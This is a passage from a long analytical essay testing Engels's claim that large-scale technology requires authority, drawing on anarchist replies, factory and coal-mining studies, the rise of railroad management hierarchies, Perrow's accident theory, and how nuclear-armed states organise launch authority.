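Winner also noticed that the essay is hard to reconcile with the first volume of Marx's *Capital*. Marx thought that mechanized industry was technically abolishing the old division of labor, which bound each worker to one small operation for life, but that capitalist ownership kept reproducing it in a worse form by making the worker an appendage of the machine. Marx therefore blamed capital's use of the machine, while Engels wrote of a despotism "independent of all social organisation". The essay's translator,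 Robert Tucker, also remarked on the inconsistency. anarchy.be's *Didn't Engels refute anarchism in his essay "On Authority"?*, a chapter of an anarchist reference work, adds that Engels contradicted himself within six years, when he wrote in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) that socialism would end people's subjection to their means of production.

Some of the conflict disappears if one separates who does a job from when it is done. Workers who rotate through all six spinning operations still have to be there when the engine starts. Marx accepted this. He compared directing large-scale work to conducting an orchestra, and added that a conductor need not own the instruments. But an orchestra is not a despotism, and Marx and Engels do disagree about whether large-scale work must be despotic.

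### Bootmakers, administrators and railway congresses

Bakunin had written an account of authority in 1870, though most readers met it only in *God and the State*, published in 1882, after his death. In *What is Authority*, he denied that he rejected all authority. He consulted the bootmaker about boots and the architect or engineer about houses, canals or railroads, but he let none of them impose their authority on him. He asked several experts, compared their opinions and kept his right to criticize. He argued that because nobody can master more than a small part of human knowledge, each person directs and takes direction in turn, in "a continual exchange of mutual, temporary, and, above all, voluntary authority and subordination".

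Bakunin was ready to follow experts only as far, and for as long, as seemed necessary to him. This works well for advice, since a customer who distrusts one bootmaker can go to another, and a bad choice harms only the customer. But a train driver cannot treat a red signal as one opinion to compare with others, and a railway on which each driver applied Bakunin's test would soon have collisions. The idea of taking turns suits a railway better, because the person who sets the signals this year can drive trains next year.

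Modern anarchists say that Engels attacked a straw man, since anarchists have always accepted agreements that bind the people who make them. The charge is only partly fair. Bakunin ended the same passage by rejecting all official and legal influence, "even that arising from universal suffrage". He had legislatures in mind, not factories, but a reader could reasonably take him to be rejecting majority rule altogether.

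The Italian anarchist Errico Malatesta gave a more careful answer in *Anarchy* (1891). He agreed that every large undertaking needs division of labor, technical direction and administration. He defined government, however, as a delegation of power, in which a few people receive or take the right to make laws for everybody and force them to obey. Administration, the "commission" that Engels had mocked, was a delegation of work, in which an engineer takes charge of a particular task by free agreement.

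During a shift, it is hard to see a difference between an engineer who answers to a shareholder and one who answers to an assembly of spinners, because everyone in the mill stops work when either shuts down a boiler. Over a year the difference is large, and it depends on whether the people who obey can replace the engineer, whether the job has limits, and what happens to someone who refuses. Engels defines authority only by the moment of obedience, so his definition leaves out these conditions. Malatesta's definition covers the whole arrangement but offers little help with handling a refusal in the middle of a shift.

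The anarchist George Barrett, whom anarchy.be quotes, argued that someone who agrees to meet a friend for a walk is using his freedom, while someone who forces a friend to come because exercise is good for him is limiting the friend's freedom. The example is persuasive because both friends agree to the walk. In a vote on working hours, however, some people lose. anarchy.be answers that the losers have agreed to cooperate and can rebel only by leaving the association. The freedom of the arrangement then depends on how easily they can leave, and a railwayman in a country with one railway would have few other places to work.

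Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and the best-known anarchist of the next generation, used an example rather than a definition. In *Free Agreement*, a chapter of *The Conquest of Bread* (1892), he cited Europe's 175,000 miles of railway. A passenger could travel from Madrid to Saint Petersburg although no central authority controlled the lines. About a hundred companies had built the network in pieces and connected them by exchanging letters and proposals. Their delegates met in congresses and brought back draft contracts, which each company could accept or reject. If owners who cared only for their dividends could manage this without a ministry of European railways, he argued, associations of workers could too.

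The railway companies were themselves hierarchies. Kropotkin knew that they mistreated their employees and admitted that large companies dictated terms to small ones. He blamed capital and the state for both, and wrote that he did not offer the companies as an ideal of economic or technical organization. But a railway director could promise that his trains would meet a neighbor's at the border partly because he could order his own staff to run them on time. Agreement between the companies may have depended on command inside them, so the example cannot show that a railway would keep its promises without that command. Kropotkin also understated the role of governments. Prussia had nationalized most of its main lines by the time he wrote, and several European states had signed a treaty on cross-border freight at Bern in 1890.

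He does show that a network can run across a continent without a single will directing it. This counts against Engels, who argued that "the railway" needs a dominant will but did not say where one railway ends and the next begins. If command is needed, it is needed at the station and on the stretch of track, and that need does not automatically extend to the whole system.

Kropotkin's other cases show how free agreements were enforced. Dutch boatmen formed guilds in which boats took turns in the order of a register, and the guild expelled anyone who jumped the queue. Expulsion is a penalty, though a mild one by the standards of a state. The English lifeboat service is closer to Engels's example of a ship. It had 293 boats in 1891 and saved 601 sailors that year. Volunteers formed the local committees, and the lifeboatmen had a say in the design of their boats. The volunteers governed nearly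 everything about the service, but once a boat was in the surf, its crew followed the orders of a coxswain, as Engels said a crew must when lives are at risk.

### Whether the machine or the owner sets the discipline

Engels asked what running a mill requires. A different objection is that he took the mill as given, although somebody had chosen to build it. Gregory Clark writes in *Factory Discipline* (2003) that before the Industrial Revolution most European industrial workers controlled their own pace, and many drank beer and talked while they worked. In the new factories, employers dictated how and when people worked.

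In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the American economist Stephen Marglin denied that efficiency explained the shift to factories. In the older "putting-out" system, merchants distributed materials to families who spun or wove at home. This was cheap, but the merchants could not make people work longer hours or stop them from keeping some of the material. Marglin argued that factories succeeded because they moved control of the work from workers to capitalists, which raised profits without any technical superiority. He took the same view of the detailed division of labor. In *Knowledge and Power* (1984), he summed up the 1974 article as arguing that capitalists gained more from the control this division gave them than society gained in efficiency.

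David Landes, a historian of European industry, replied to Marglin in 1986 with an article called "What Do Bosses Really Do?" He accepted that employers wanted control, but argued that they had wanted it for a long time and that factories spread only when power-driven machines could compete with cheap cottage production. If Landes is right, Engels's mill is close to a technical necessity, whereas Marglin's account attributes much of its discipline to the owners' interests.

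The economic historian Maxine Berg, in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (1988), checked both arguments against the British textile industry and found neither satisfactory. Landes had said that the water frame, Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, ran on power in factories from the start. Berg cites evidence that the machine Arkwright patented in 1769 was small and turned by a handle. A replica in London's Science Museum spins well, and families could have used such machines at home. But Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. Berg quotes an account that says the partnership feared cottagers would copy the machine and escape the patent. That motive is a guess, but the licensing terms kept the machine out of cottages whatever the reason for them. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, people no longer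 thought of the water frame as a small machine.

The spinning jenny, by contrast, spread through Lancashire as a cottage machine with 12 to 16 spindles, and larger versions later filled workshops. People at the time saw that the size of a machine affected who would own it. A petition that Berg quotes described jennies as "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines as generally belonging to the rich. In 1779 crowds attacked ten factories, which counts against Landes's belief that the new machines met almost no resistance.

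Berg criticises Marglin for paying so much attention to the factory as a place of supervision that he neglected the machine. Marx had seen that a machine which sets the pace controls workers in a way that no overseer can. Berg also gives examples that fit neither man's account well. Clothiers in West Yorkshire owned mills cooperatively. Ribbon weavers in Coventry had "cottage-factories", in which a shared steam engine drove looms in a row of houses. The steam still fixed the hours when a loom could run, as Engels said it must, but a weaver could leave the loom to eat dinner without asking anyone.

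These arrangements did not last, and the craft economies that Berg lists eventually lost out to mass production in international competition. Over the long run, that partly supports Landes. It supports Engels less, because he claimed that the discipline was independent of social organization, whereas the patent terms, the ownership of mills and access to credit helped determine who worked under it.

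Anarchists also point to "working to rule", in which workers do exactly what management has ordered and nothing else. Production slows or stops, because factories depend on employees to solve problems that their orders don't cover. anarchy.be also cites the Russian railways, which the Bolsheviks put under military-style labor discipline in 1920 and which broke down disastrously that winter. The railway case is weak evidence, since civil war had already wrecked the lines. Working to rule is better evidence, but it shows only that command is not enough to run a factory, and command could still be necessary.

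### The same coal face under two organizations

A case in which the organization changes while the machinery stays the same would help resolve the dispute. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, led by the psychologist Eric Trist, found one in British coal mines after the Second World War. In longwall mining, miners work a single face that may be well over a hundred yards long, in a repeating cycle of shifts. One shift cuts into the seam, another moves the conveyor forward and advances the tunnels, and a third loads the coal. If one shift falls behind, the next cannot do its work.

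Under the conventional arrangement, each man had one task and a separate rate of pay for it. The shifts never met, and they blamed one another for delays, so managers had to coordinate them from outside. The technology itself may not have required this supervision, because in some Durham pits teams of about forty men had taken responsibility for the whole cycle. The members learned several tasks, shared them out among themselves and divided a common wage. When a shift finished its part of the cycle early, it started the next one.

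Trist and his colleagues compared a conventional face with one of these "composite" faces that used the same technology in the same seam.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts that ended behind the cycle | 69% | 5% |
| Absence from work | 20% | 8.2% |

The comparison involves only two faces, the pay systems differed along with the organization, and the researchers came to favor the composite method. Managers also still ran the rest of the mine. Even so, an arrangement that supposedly could not work did better on every one of these measures in actual use, which is the kind of proof needed to show that a functional equivalent exists.

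Engels could correctly reply that the composite team had authority too. The cycle set the order of the work, and a man who ignored the team's allocation would have let down forty others. Still, his conclusion rules out few ways of organizing work. The longwall required a binding order of tasks, but it did not require the separate trades and constant coordination by managers that an observer of the conventional face might well have thought essential.

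The Barcelona tramways, which employed about 7,000 people, are an example of worker control in a larger system. The anarchist union took them over in July 1936, after workers helped defeat a military uprising in the city. Gaston Leval, an anarchist who documented the collectives, reported that the trams were running again within days. A workers' representative and an engineer chosen in agreement with the union headed each section, and general assemblies dealt with matters that affected everybody. Passenger numbers rose from about 184 million in 1936 to 234 million in 1937.

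The increase is weaker evidence than Leval thought, because refugees were crowding into the city and the war left little fuel for other vehicles. He was also a partisan of the experiment, which ended with Franco's victory after less than three years. But a city tramway needs timetables and someone to enforce them, and the collective provided both without private owners. Section heads and committees ran the system, much as Engels said they would have to on a railway. Barcelona is evidence against the view that transport needs a boss appointed from above, but not against Engels's broader claim.

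### Obedience on a ship in danger

The ship is the only one of Engels's examples in which he rules out a vote, so it is the only one that supports a requirement for personal command. Even here, he may have confused whether one person must command with whether the crew can choose that person. According to Charles Johnson's *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), pirate crews of the early eighteenth century elected their captains and could depose them. The captain had absolute power during a chase or a battle, and the crew decided most other things by majority. Even if danger at sea requires one person to command for an hour, the crew can still choose and remove the captain.

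In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a study of flight operations on American aircraft carriers that raises a doubt about whether moments of danger require obedience to one will. A carrier may launch or land a plane every minute or so, on a short deck crowded with other aircraft, fuel and people. The navy has a strict hierarchy of ranks, and by Engels's reasoning such obedience should matter most there. Yet the researchers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations at once on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might review the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor who had stopped operations in good faith and turned out to be wrong.

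On a flight deck, a loose tool or a badly placed aircraft may be visible to only one person, and a warning passed up the chain of command would arrive too late. Everyone still has to obey that person's warning instantly, so Engels was right that the work requires obedience, but he was wrong to assume that people must always obey the same person or the one at the top.

The case gives the anarchists limited support. The sailor's authority is only to stop operations, and stopping by mistake is usually safer than continuing by mistake, though it may not be for a pilot who is short of fuel. Orders to launch and the choice of mission still come from above. The navy granted the power to stop, trains its crews to use it and can withdraw it, and a sailor who dislikes the terms cannot simply resign. The carrier does show that a dangerous technology can need some authority at the bottom of an organization,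 even in a military hierarchy.

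## Railroad accidents and the rise of managerial hierarchy

Unlike a sailor who stops work on a flight deck, the crew of an early American train often could not see the danger, because it was another train several miles away behind a hill. Alfred Chandler, an American business historian, argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that this problem had created a new kind of organization, and that long railroads could run safely only under a hierarchy of salaried managers. Engels had asserted in a few lines that a railway needs a dominant will, whereas Chandler described how particular companies came to have one.

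### Two trains on one track

Suppose stations A and B are 20 miles apart on a single track, with a siding halfway where one train can let another pass. A train leaves each station at 9:00 and runs at 20 miles an hour, so they should meet at the siding at 9:30. One morning the train from B leaves fifteen minutes late. There is no telegraph, so the conductor waiting at the siding cannot tell whether the other train is late, has broken down or never left. He waits until 9:40 and then goes on. By that time the late train has covered a little over 8 miles and is less than 2 miles away. The trains are closing at a combined 40 miles an hour and will collide in two and a half minutes unless they stop. If a curve hides each from the other until they are a quarter of a mile apart, the crews have about 22 seconds to stop, using brakes that men on the cars must tighten by hand.

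The company could require a late train to wait until it is exactly one hour behind, and then follow the timetable with an hour added to every time. Other crews then know when to expect it, even without news of it. This is better than telling conductors to wait for as long as it takes, because then one broken engine would stop the line until somebody walked to the siding with the news. The one-hour rule fails if any conductor has not heard of it or tries to make up lost time.

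### The Western Railroad collision

The Western Railroad ran from Worcester, Massachusetts, over the Berkshire hills toward Albany, New York. Workers finished the track as far as the New York border on October 4, 1841. The next day two passenger trains collided head-on at full speed in the hills west of Springfield. The crash killed a conductor named Warren and a child and injured seventeen others.

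Warren's eastbound train reached the village of Chester fifty minutes late. The company's printed rules required him to wait there for the westbound train, but he went on at great speed. The chief engineer had also written him an order much like the one-hour rule. If Warren was late, he was to wait at Pittsfield until he was an hour behind schedule and then stay an hour behind for the rest of the trip. The conductor carrying the order met Warren at Pittsfield but failed to give it to him.

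The company therefore already had rules and a superior who gave orders, but it had no way to check that an order had arrived or to reach Warren once he had left the station. A committee of directors investigated at Springfield and invited three local citizens to hear the evidence. A committee of the Massachusetts legislature, which had lent the company much of its capital, also investigated the accidents on the line and did not find the directors guilty of neglect.

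The chief engineer was George Whistler, a former army officer. Later in 1841 the company adopted a plan for avoiding collisions and governing its employees. The plan split the line into divisions, each with its own managers for trains, track and machinery, who reported to superiors in Springfield. One person was now responsible for each kind of work on any stretch of line. Chandler called this the first "modern, carefully defined, internal organizational structure" in an American business. *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (Kracman, 2025) quotes this passage in order to dispute it.

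### McCallum's system on the Erie

In 1854, Daniel McCallum, a Scottish-born engineer, became general superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad, whose line was more than 400 miles long. He argued that a superintendent could run a fifty-mile road by personal attention, because he knew the men and saw the work, but that a very long road needed a system. He observed that large railroads were doing worse financially than small ones, and he blamed their management.

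McCallum split the Erie into geographical divisions and wrote down his principles. Each officer was to have defined responsibilities and enough power to carry them out. His superiors were to have the means of knowing whether he had done so, and to hear promptly of any failure. McCallum wanted "a complete daily history of details in all their minutiae". Subordinates supplied it through regular reports, some of which reached him by telegraph within hours.

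Quotewise's *Daniel McCallum* reprints one of McCallum's rules for preventing collisions. When a slow train reached the station where a faster one was due to overtake it, its conductor had to report to the division superintendent. He could not leave until the faster train had passed, unless the superintendent gave him a special order. Under such a rule, the conductor in the example above would not have to guess, because somebody with news of both trains would decide for him.

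McCallum also worked with the civil engineer George Holt Henshaw on a chart of the company, *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization*, which gave the number and class of employees in every department as of September 1855. According to C82's *New York and Erie Railroad Organizational Diagram*, the chart puts the president, the directors and the general superintendent at the bottom, like the roots of a tree. Rosenthal (2013), in *Big data in the age of the telegraph*, argues that the plan empowered managers close to the work by making clear who received which information. McCallum's hierarchy was strict about reporting, but division superintendents held most of the general superintendent's powers within their own territory, which left many decisions about trains to people far below the top.

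Engine drivers on the Erie struck against McCallum's rules in 1854 and 1856. One disputed rule held drivers responsible for accidents at switches that other employees might have left in the wrong position. McCallum left the company in 1857 and the Erie kept its hierarchy, but the strikes suggest that some of his demands were his own choice rather than something the railroad needed.

### Chandler's argument in four premises

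Chandler had made much of his case by 1965 in *The Railroads*, an article which argued that managing scattered property and thousands of specialized workers had produced the basic plan of the modern corporation. Set out in the same form as Hayes's argument about plutonium, his claim reads:

1. A long railroad runs safely and regularly only if somebody coordinates the trains and maintains the engines, track and stations over hundreds of miles.
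2. Only a hierarchy of full-time salaried managers can do that job.
3. The hierarchy spreads. Chandler traced it from the railroads to large retailers and manufacturers that also handled goods in great volume and at high speed.
4. Companies keep the technology and the hierarchy, because managers can coordinate the flow of goods more cheaply than separate firms dealing through the market.

Chandler's third premise concerns other companies, not the state, so his claim is about internal conditions and could be true in a democracy or a dictatorship. He still put it strongly, writing that operating needs "demanded the creation of the first administrative hierarchies in American business".

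The evidence that railroads needed close coordination is good, since the 1841 collision happened for lack of it. The evidence that only a managerial hierarchy could provide it is weaker. As Winner observed, Chandler showed that the small family firm could not handle the task in most cases, which rules out one alternative. Chandler did not consider whether workers could have elected the managers, or whether many small companies could have cooperated. Short railroads also managed without much hierarchy, so the need for it must have come from distance and traffic, not from the technology alone.

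His first premise also combines preventing collisions with comparing the costs of a company's divisions. McCallum's reports served both purposes, but preventing collisions requires someone to decide which train goes first, and that does not depend on head office's cost accounting. A company could therefore need a dispatcher without needing most of the managers that Chandler described.

### The army, the owners and the balance sheet

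Historians have disputed Chandler's account on several grounds, and John, in *Elaborations, Revisions, Dissents*, reviewed the first two decades of responses. One group denies that the railroads invented managerial hierarchy. Kracman draws on Charles O'Connell, Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve to argue that the US Army had it first. From 1817 John Calhoun, the secretary of war, gave each staff department, such as the engineers or the quartermasters, a chief in Washington who was responsible for it. Andrew Jackson, who commanded the army's southern division, threatened to resign because Washington had recalled an engineer from his territory without telling him. Calhoun compromised by letting the departments keep authority over their own officers but sending orders through the regional commanders. Railroads later had the same kind of dispute. By the mid-1850s the quartermasters had an annual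 budget of over $5 million, about twice what the Pennsylvania Railroad spent on operations.

A law of 1824 allowed the army to lend engineers to private companies, and three groups of army engineers began surveying for the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad in 1827. One of their officers, William McNeill, drafted the company's engineering rules and later said he had modeled them on the army's, copying some passages word for word. McNeill, Whistler and a third army engineer then wrote the Western's first rulebook in 1840, a year before the collision. There is therefore documentary evidence that these two railroads borrowed from the army. For the Erie, the only evidence is similar language, since McCallum had no obvious military background at the time. Chandler knew about the army engineers and maintained that the managers of the 1850s "did not borrow" but reasoned their way to a solution.

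The army had a managerial hierarchy before the railroads did. Hoskin and Macve doubt that the two found the same answer to the same problem of controlling people and supplies over great distances. They point out that early railroads often earned easy returns and did not need to be efficient to survive. They argue that managers adopted such elaborate systems because the methods, which came from the training of cadets at West Point, gave them a powerful means of controlling employees, who learned to measure themselves against a required performance. If so, the hierarchy spread because trained men brought it with them. It could still have prevented accidents, but its adoption by railroad after railroad would be weak evidence that railroads required it.

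In *Organizing America* (2002), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that regional networks of smaller firms could have been as efficient as large corporations and done less harm to society. In his view, large corporations came to dominate because wealthy investors persuaded legislators and judges to write laws that favored them. He called corporate bureaucracy "the best unobtrusive control device that elites ever had".

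The Western's history is a small test of whether independent companies could have cooperated. Its trains connected at Worcester with a separate company's line to Boston, and the two firms carried joint traffic for a quarter of a century, much as Kropotkin said the European companies did. But they argued constantly over fares, and in 1844 three arbitrators had to set the Boston company's share of the freight charges, at two and seven-eighths cents per ton per mile on most goods. The arrangement could also be dangerous. In December 1840 a heavy engine pulling empty freight cars ran out of control down the slope into Springfield, went through the wall of the engine house and killed four employees. Investigators found that the train had too few brakes. Some of its cars belonged to the Boston company, whose freight cars had none. A single owner could have ordered brakes for every car, but a contract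 or a law could also have required them.

The historian Richard White questioned whether the hierarchies did their job well. In *Railroaded* (2011), a study of railroads in the American West, he described managers who could not trust their own figures and who fought one another, and companies that built track well before there was traffic for it. The companies survived on public subsidies, political influence and repeated reorganization. After the financial panic of 1893, receivers, whom courts appoint to run bankrupt firms, controlled about a quarter of the country's railroad mileage. White's evidence weakens Chandler's fourth premise, because companies that survive this way have not proved their efficiency in competition. It weakens the second premise less, because the receivers kept the trains running with the same superintendents and dispatchers.

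### Machines that took over part of the command

Equipment took over some of the work that railroads had done through orders and obedience. On many single-track lines in Britain, a driver could enter a section of track only if he carried that section's token. With one token for each section, two trains could not meet head-on unless a driver broke the rule. But if two trains had to go the same way in succession, the first would leave the token at the wrong end for the second. In 1878 Edward Tyer solved this with a pair of electrically linked machines, one at each end of the section, which held a stock of tokens but released only one at a time. The conductor at the siding no longer needed a superior to tell him whether the way was clear, because having the token meant that it was.

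Other devices served a similar purpose. Block signals keep trains out of any section of line that another train occupies. Interlocking connects the levers in a signal box so that nobody can set signals and switches for conflicting routes at the same time. Before the air brake, an engine driver whistled for brakemen, who ran along the cars turning the hand brakes. George Westinghouse's compressed-air brake let the driver stop the whole train himself, and a later automatic version also applied the brakes if the train broke apart.

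Charles Francis Adams Jr., who had served as a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts, pressed for wider use of the Westinghouse brake, interlocking and electric signals in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879). He had seen how a well-established chain of command could fail. In 1871 an express ran into the back of a local train at Revere, north of Boston, and killed 29 people. American Heritage's *The Great Rail Wreck At Revere* identifies rigidity as the basic cause. The Eastern Railroad ran its trains by the timetable and did not use the telegraph to direct them, even that evening, when heavy traffic had made the timetable useless.

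Companies were often slow to buy the equipment until laws required it. Britain required block signaling, interlocking and continuous brakes on passenger lines from 1889, after a runaway train killed about 80 people near Armagh, in Ireland. In 1893 Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers on American interstate trains. Even so, 3,632 American railroad employees died in accidents in one year around 1904. Among the roughly 300,000 who worked on trains and engines and in the yards, about one in 130 died that year. These companies had had managerial hierarchies for half a century, so hierarchy was not enough to make railroads safe for their workers.

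Missed meeting points continued to cause collisions after the nineteenth century. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Penn Central Company Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970) describes a head-on collision in August 1969 between two commuter trains on a single-track branch, where one train should have waited for the other. After another such collision killed 25 people near Los Angeles in 2008, Congress required equipment that stops a train automatically when its crew misses a signal. The railroads finished installing it in 2020.

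These devices can replace particular orders, but not the whole organization. People still have to maintain them and decide which train goes first, and some of the devices concentrated control. From the 1920s, a dispatcher at one desk could set the switches and signals for a long stretch of line. Crews had fewer orders to remember and the dispatcher had more power, but the equipment made the worst mistakes physically difficult for both. Chandler's second premise holds best for the decades before such equipment existed, so the requirement he found belonged to a stage of the technology.

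### Systems that need two kinds of control

Perrow had already asked, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), what sort of control a dangerous system needs. He classified systems by how tightly coupled and how complex they are. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for delay or improvisation. In a *complex* system, parts that designers thought were separate can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. In a linear system, by contrast, the parts interact in a familiar sequence.

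| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Most manufacturing: central or local control will do | Railways and dams: central control suits them |
| **Complex** | Universities and research: local control suits them | Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons: both kinds of control at once |

Tight coupling favors central control because operators have no time to debate and must follow instructions worked out beforehand. Complexity favors local control because nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen failure, so the people on the spot need freedom to investigate. Perrow thought an organization could not fully do both. He concluded that serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to happen now and then, which is why he called them "normal". He also concluded that people should give up nuclear power.

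His leading case was the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Other instruments led them to think the system held too much water. They had been trained to prevent that, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Following their training made the accident worse, and a stricter chain of command would not have helped unless someone in it had understood what was happening.

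The navy combines a strict chain of command with the right of any sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck to halt operations, which seems to count against Perrow. A right to stop helps a reactor operator less, because halting usually makes a flight deck safer at once, whereas a reactor that has shut down still produces heat from radioactive decay, at first about 6 or 7 percent of its full power. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within seconds of the first fault, and this leftover heat did the damage.

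If Perrow is right, reactors are a poor example of a technology that needs authoritarian management, since rigid obedience inside the plant is one of the dangers. But his argument concerns accidents, and Hayes worried mainly about theft and sabotage. Guards protecting a plant against those threats may well need a discipline that would be harmful in the control room.

### From the company to the government

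Chandler described hierarchies within companies, but Winner cited executives who took the firm as a model for government. Leonard Silk and David Vogel reported these executives' views in *Ethics and Profits* (1976). The executives regarded the firm as the most important institution in society. They asked how well democracy could work for a nation if it did not work in the firm, especially when the government interfered with what firms had achieved. Winner thought such attitudes were spreading, and that many people wanted stronger central management of problems like the energy crisis rather than wider public participation.

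Silk and Vogel reported executives' opinions without a comparison group. People who already like hierarchy may be more likely to become executives, and executives in the mid-1970s had reason to resent new environmental and safety regulations. Silk and Vogel also did not show that these opinions changed how the country was governed.

Railroad managers acquired great political influence, and McCallum brought his methods into government when he ran the Union's military railroads during the Civil War. But voters also gained some control over the companies. In the 1870s farmers in Illinois and neighboring states won laws that limited what railroads could charge, and in 1887 Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal agency of its kind, to regulate them.

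## Command over nuclear weapons

Railroad hierarchies left room for public control from outside, but the atom bomb, Winner's clearest case, is a harder test. If the requirement claim is true of anything, it should be true of the bomb. Winner wrote that the bomb's chain of command has to be centralized and closed to anything that might make it unpredictable, and that the bomb's internal social system "must be authoritarian; there is no other way". He gave little argument for this because he thought the reasons "should be clear to anyone".

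### Always and never

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist who has worked for the National Security Council, describes nuclear command as an always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always launch when the proper authority orders it and must never launch or explode otherwise. Giles Arceneaux and Feaver explain the consequences in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022).

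Commanders are more likely to be able to launch nuclear weapons when ordered if the power to launch is spread among them. If only a president can release the weapons, an enemy who kills the president or destroys the communications may escape retaliation, whereas commanders who already hold complete weapons can respond within minutes. The need to prevent unauthorized use is a reason to store warheads away from missiles, lock them, and require several people to agree at every step. Each of these precautions slows a launch and gives an enemy something else to destroy.

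American land-based missiles illustrate the trade-off. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) says that five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty missiles. When they receive an order, the officers in each crew turn their keys together to cast a "vote", and two votes launch the missiles. Suppose, with invented figures, that each crew has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to carry out a genuine order and a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting without one, and that the crews act independently.

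| Votes needed, out of five | Chance that a genuine order fails | Chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| Two | about 1 in 2,200 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Five | about 2 in 5 | 1 in a million billion |

No row is best in both columns. Requiring a second vote makes an unordered launch 500 times less likely by dividing power among the crews, without giving their commander more power. Real crews are not independent, because a false order from above would reach all five at once. They also need a way to check that an order is genuine.

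### One president and many keys

The United States had not resolved this dilemma when it first used nuclear weapons. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote on a memorandum that the army must not drop a third bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. Harry Truman had barely taken part in ordering the first two. He then tightened his control, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use an atomic bomb, and in September 1948 the National Security Council made the president's sole authority official policy. The weapons still had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, and that "History had given him this power."

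Dwight Eisenhower feared a surprise attack and delegated some of his authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 he allowed air defense forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 he had approved instructions that let certain top commanders use them if there was no time or way to reach him. Burr (2001) notes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that the permission also covered a major conventional attack on American forces abroad. In January 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a thermonuclear war if he could not reach the White House. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic, full-scale strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack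 on the United States.

Lyndon Johnson cut back these permissions, and the last known one ended in 1992. For more than thirty years, command over the American bomb was less centralized than Winner describes. Presidents could take the power back partly because warning and communications had improved and partly because engineers had developed permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, distinguish these enabling codes from authenticating codes, which prove that an order comes from somebody entitled to give it. The card an American president carries only authenticates him, and the codes that unlock the weapons go out to the crews with the launch order. Submarines came under this system last, and the navy finished fitting coded controls to their missiles in 1997.

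Nobody below the president can launch nuclear weapons alone. Launching a submarine's missiles reportedly takes four people. The president, however, needs no one's consent, and might have less than ten minutes to decide in an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes an estimate that about 250 separate systems support that decision.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, and Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have questioned an unexpected launch order. But the crews in their bunkers cannot judge whether an order is lawful. Two senior officials did not trust the system to stop a reckless president. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order from Richard Nixon. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark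 Milley asked officers to involve him in any launch. Neither man had the legal power to block an order. Winner thought authoritarian command was necessary to keep the use of nuclear weapons predictable. The American system does not fully achieve this, because it guards against unpredictable behavior by everyone except the president.

### Five answers to the same problem

Vipin Narang observed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019) that all nuclear-armed states must eventually hand the weapons to the people who will fire them. Arceneaux and Feaver therefore classify states by when this handover happens. The table draws on their account of the arrangements as of 2022.

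| | Who may order use | What prevents unauthorized use in peacetime | When crews gain the ability to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Code locks and multiple keys | With the order |
| Britain | The prime minister | Naval discipline and multiple keys; no code locks | Always, while on patrol |
| China | Party leaders, through the Central Military Commission | Warheads stored apart from missiles, under a political commissar | Late in a crisis |
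| India | The prime minister | Civilian control of components; probably code locks | Late in a crisis |
| Pakistan | Officially a body chaired by the prime minister, in practice the army | Disassembled weapons; simple code locks | Early in a crisis |

Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the captain of each of the country's missile submarines. The letter, kept in a safe on board, tells the captain what to do if he can no longer reach the government. He needs no code from London to launch. For decades the armed forces successfully resisted locks that would require one, and the arrangement outlived the Soviet threat that had once seemed to justify it. Arceneaux and Feaver attribute this to military influence over nuclear policy and perhaps to habit.

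India's politicians kept control of nuclear weapons away from the military. At least until the mid-2000s, a civilian agency held the bombs' nuclear cores while the defense research organization held the triggers. India has since put some missiles in canisters with their warheads already attached, which weakens this safeguard. Pakistan fears India's larger conventional forces and plans to ready its weapons early in a crisis, and technical teams at its bases can probably bypass the locks on the weapons.

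In each of these countries, the top leaders of the state or the army give the order, and crews have no say in whether to go to war. Lewis and Tertrais find that rules requiring two people to act together are common, and that the people with legal authority to order an attack rank far above those physically able to carry one out. Winner is right to the extent that a nuclear arsenal seems to need a settled rule about who may order its use, and people who obey that rule.

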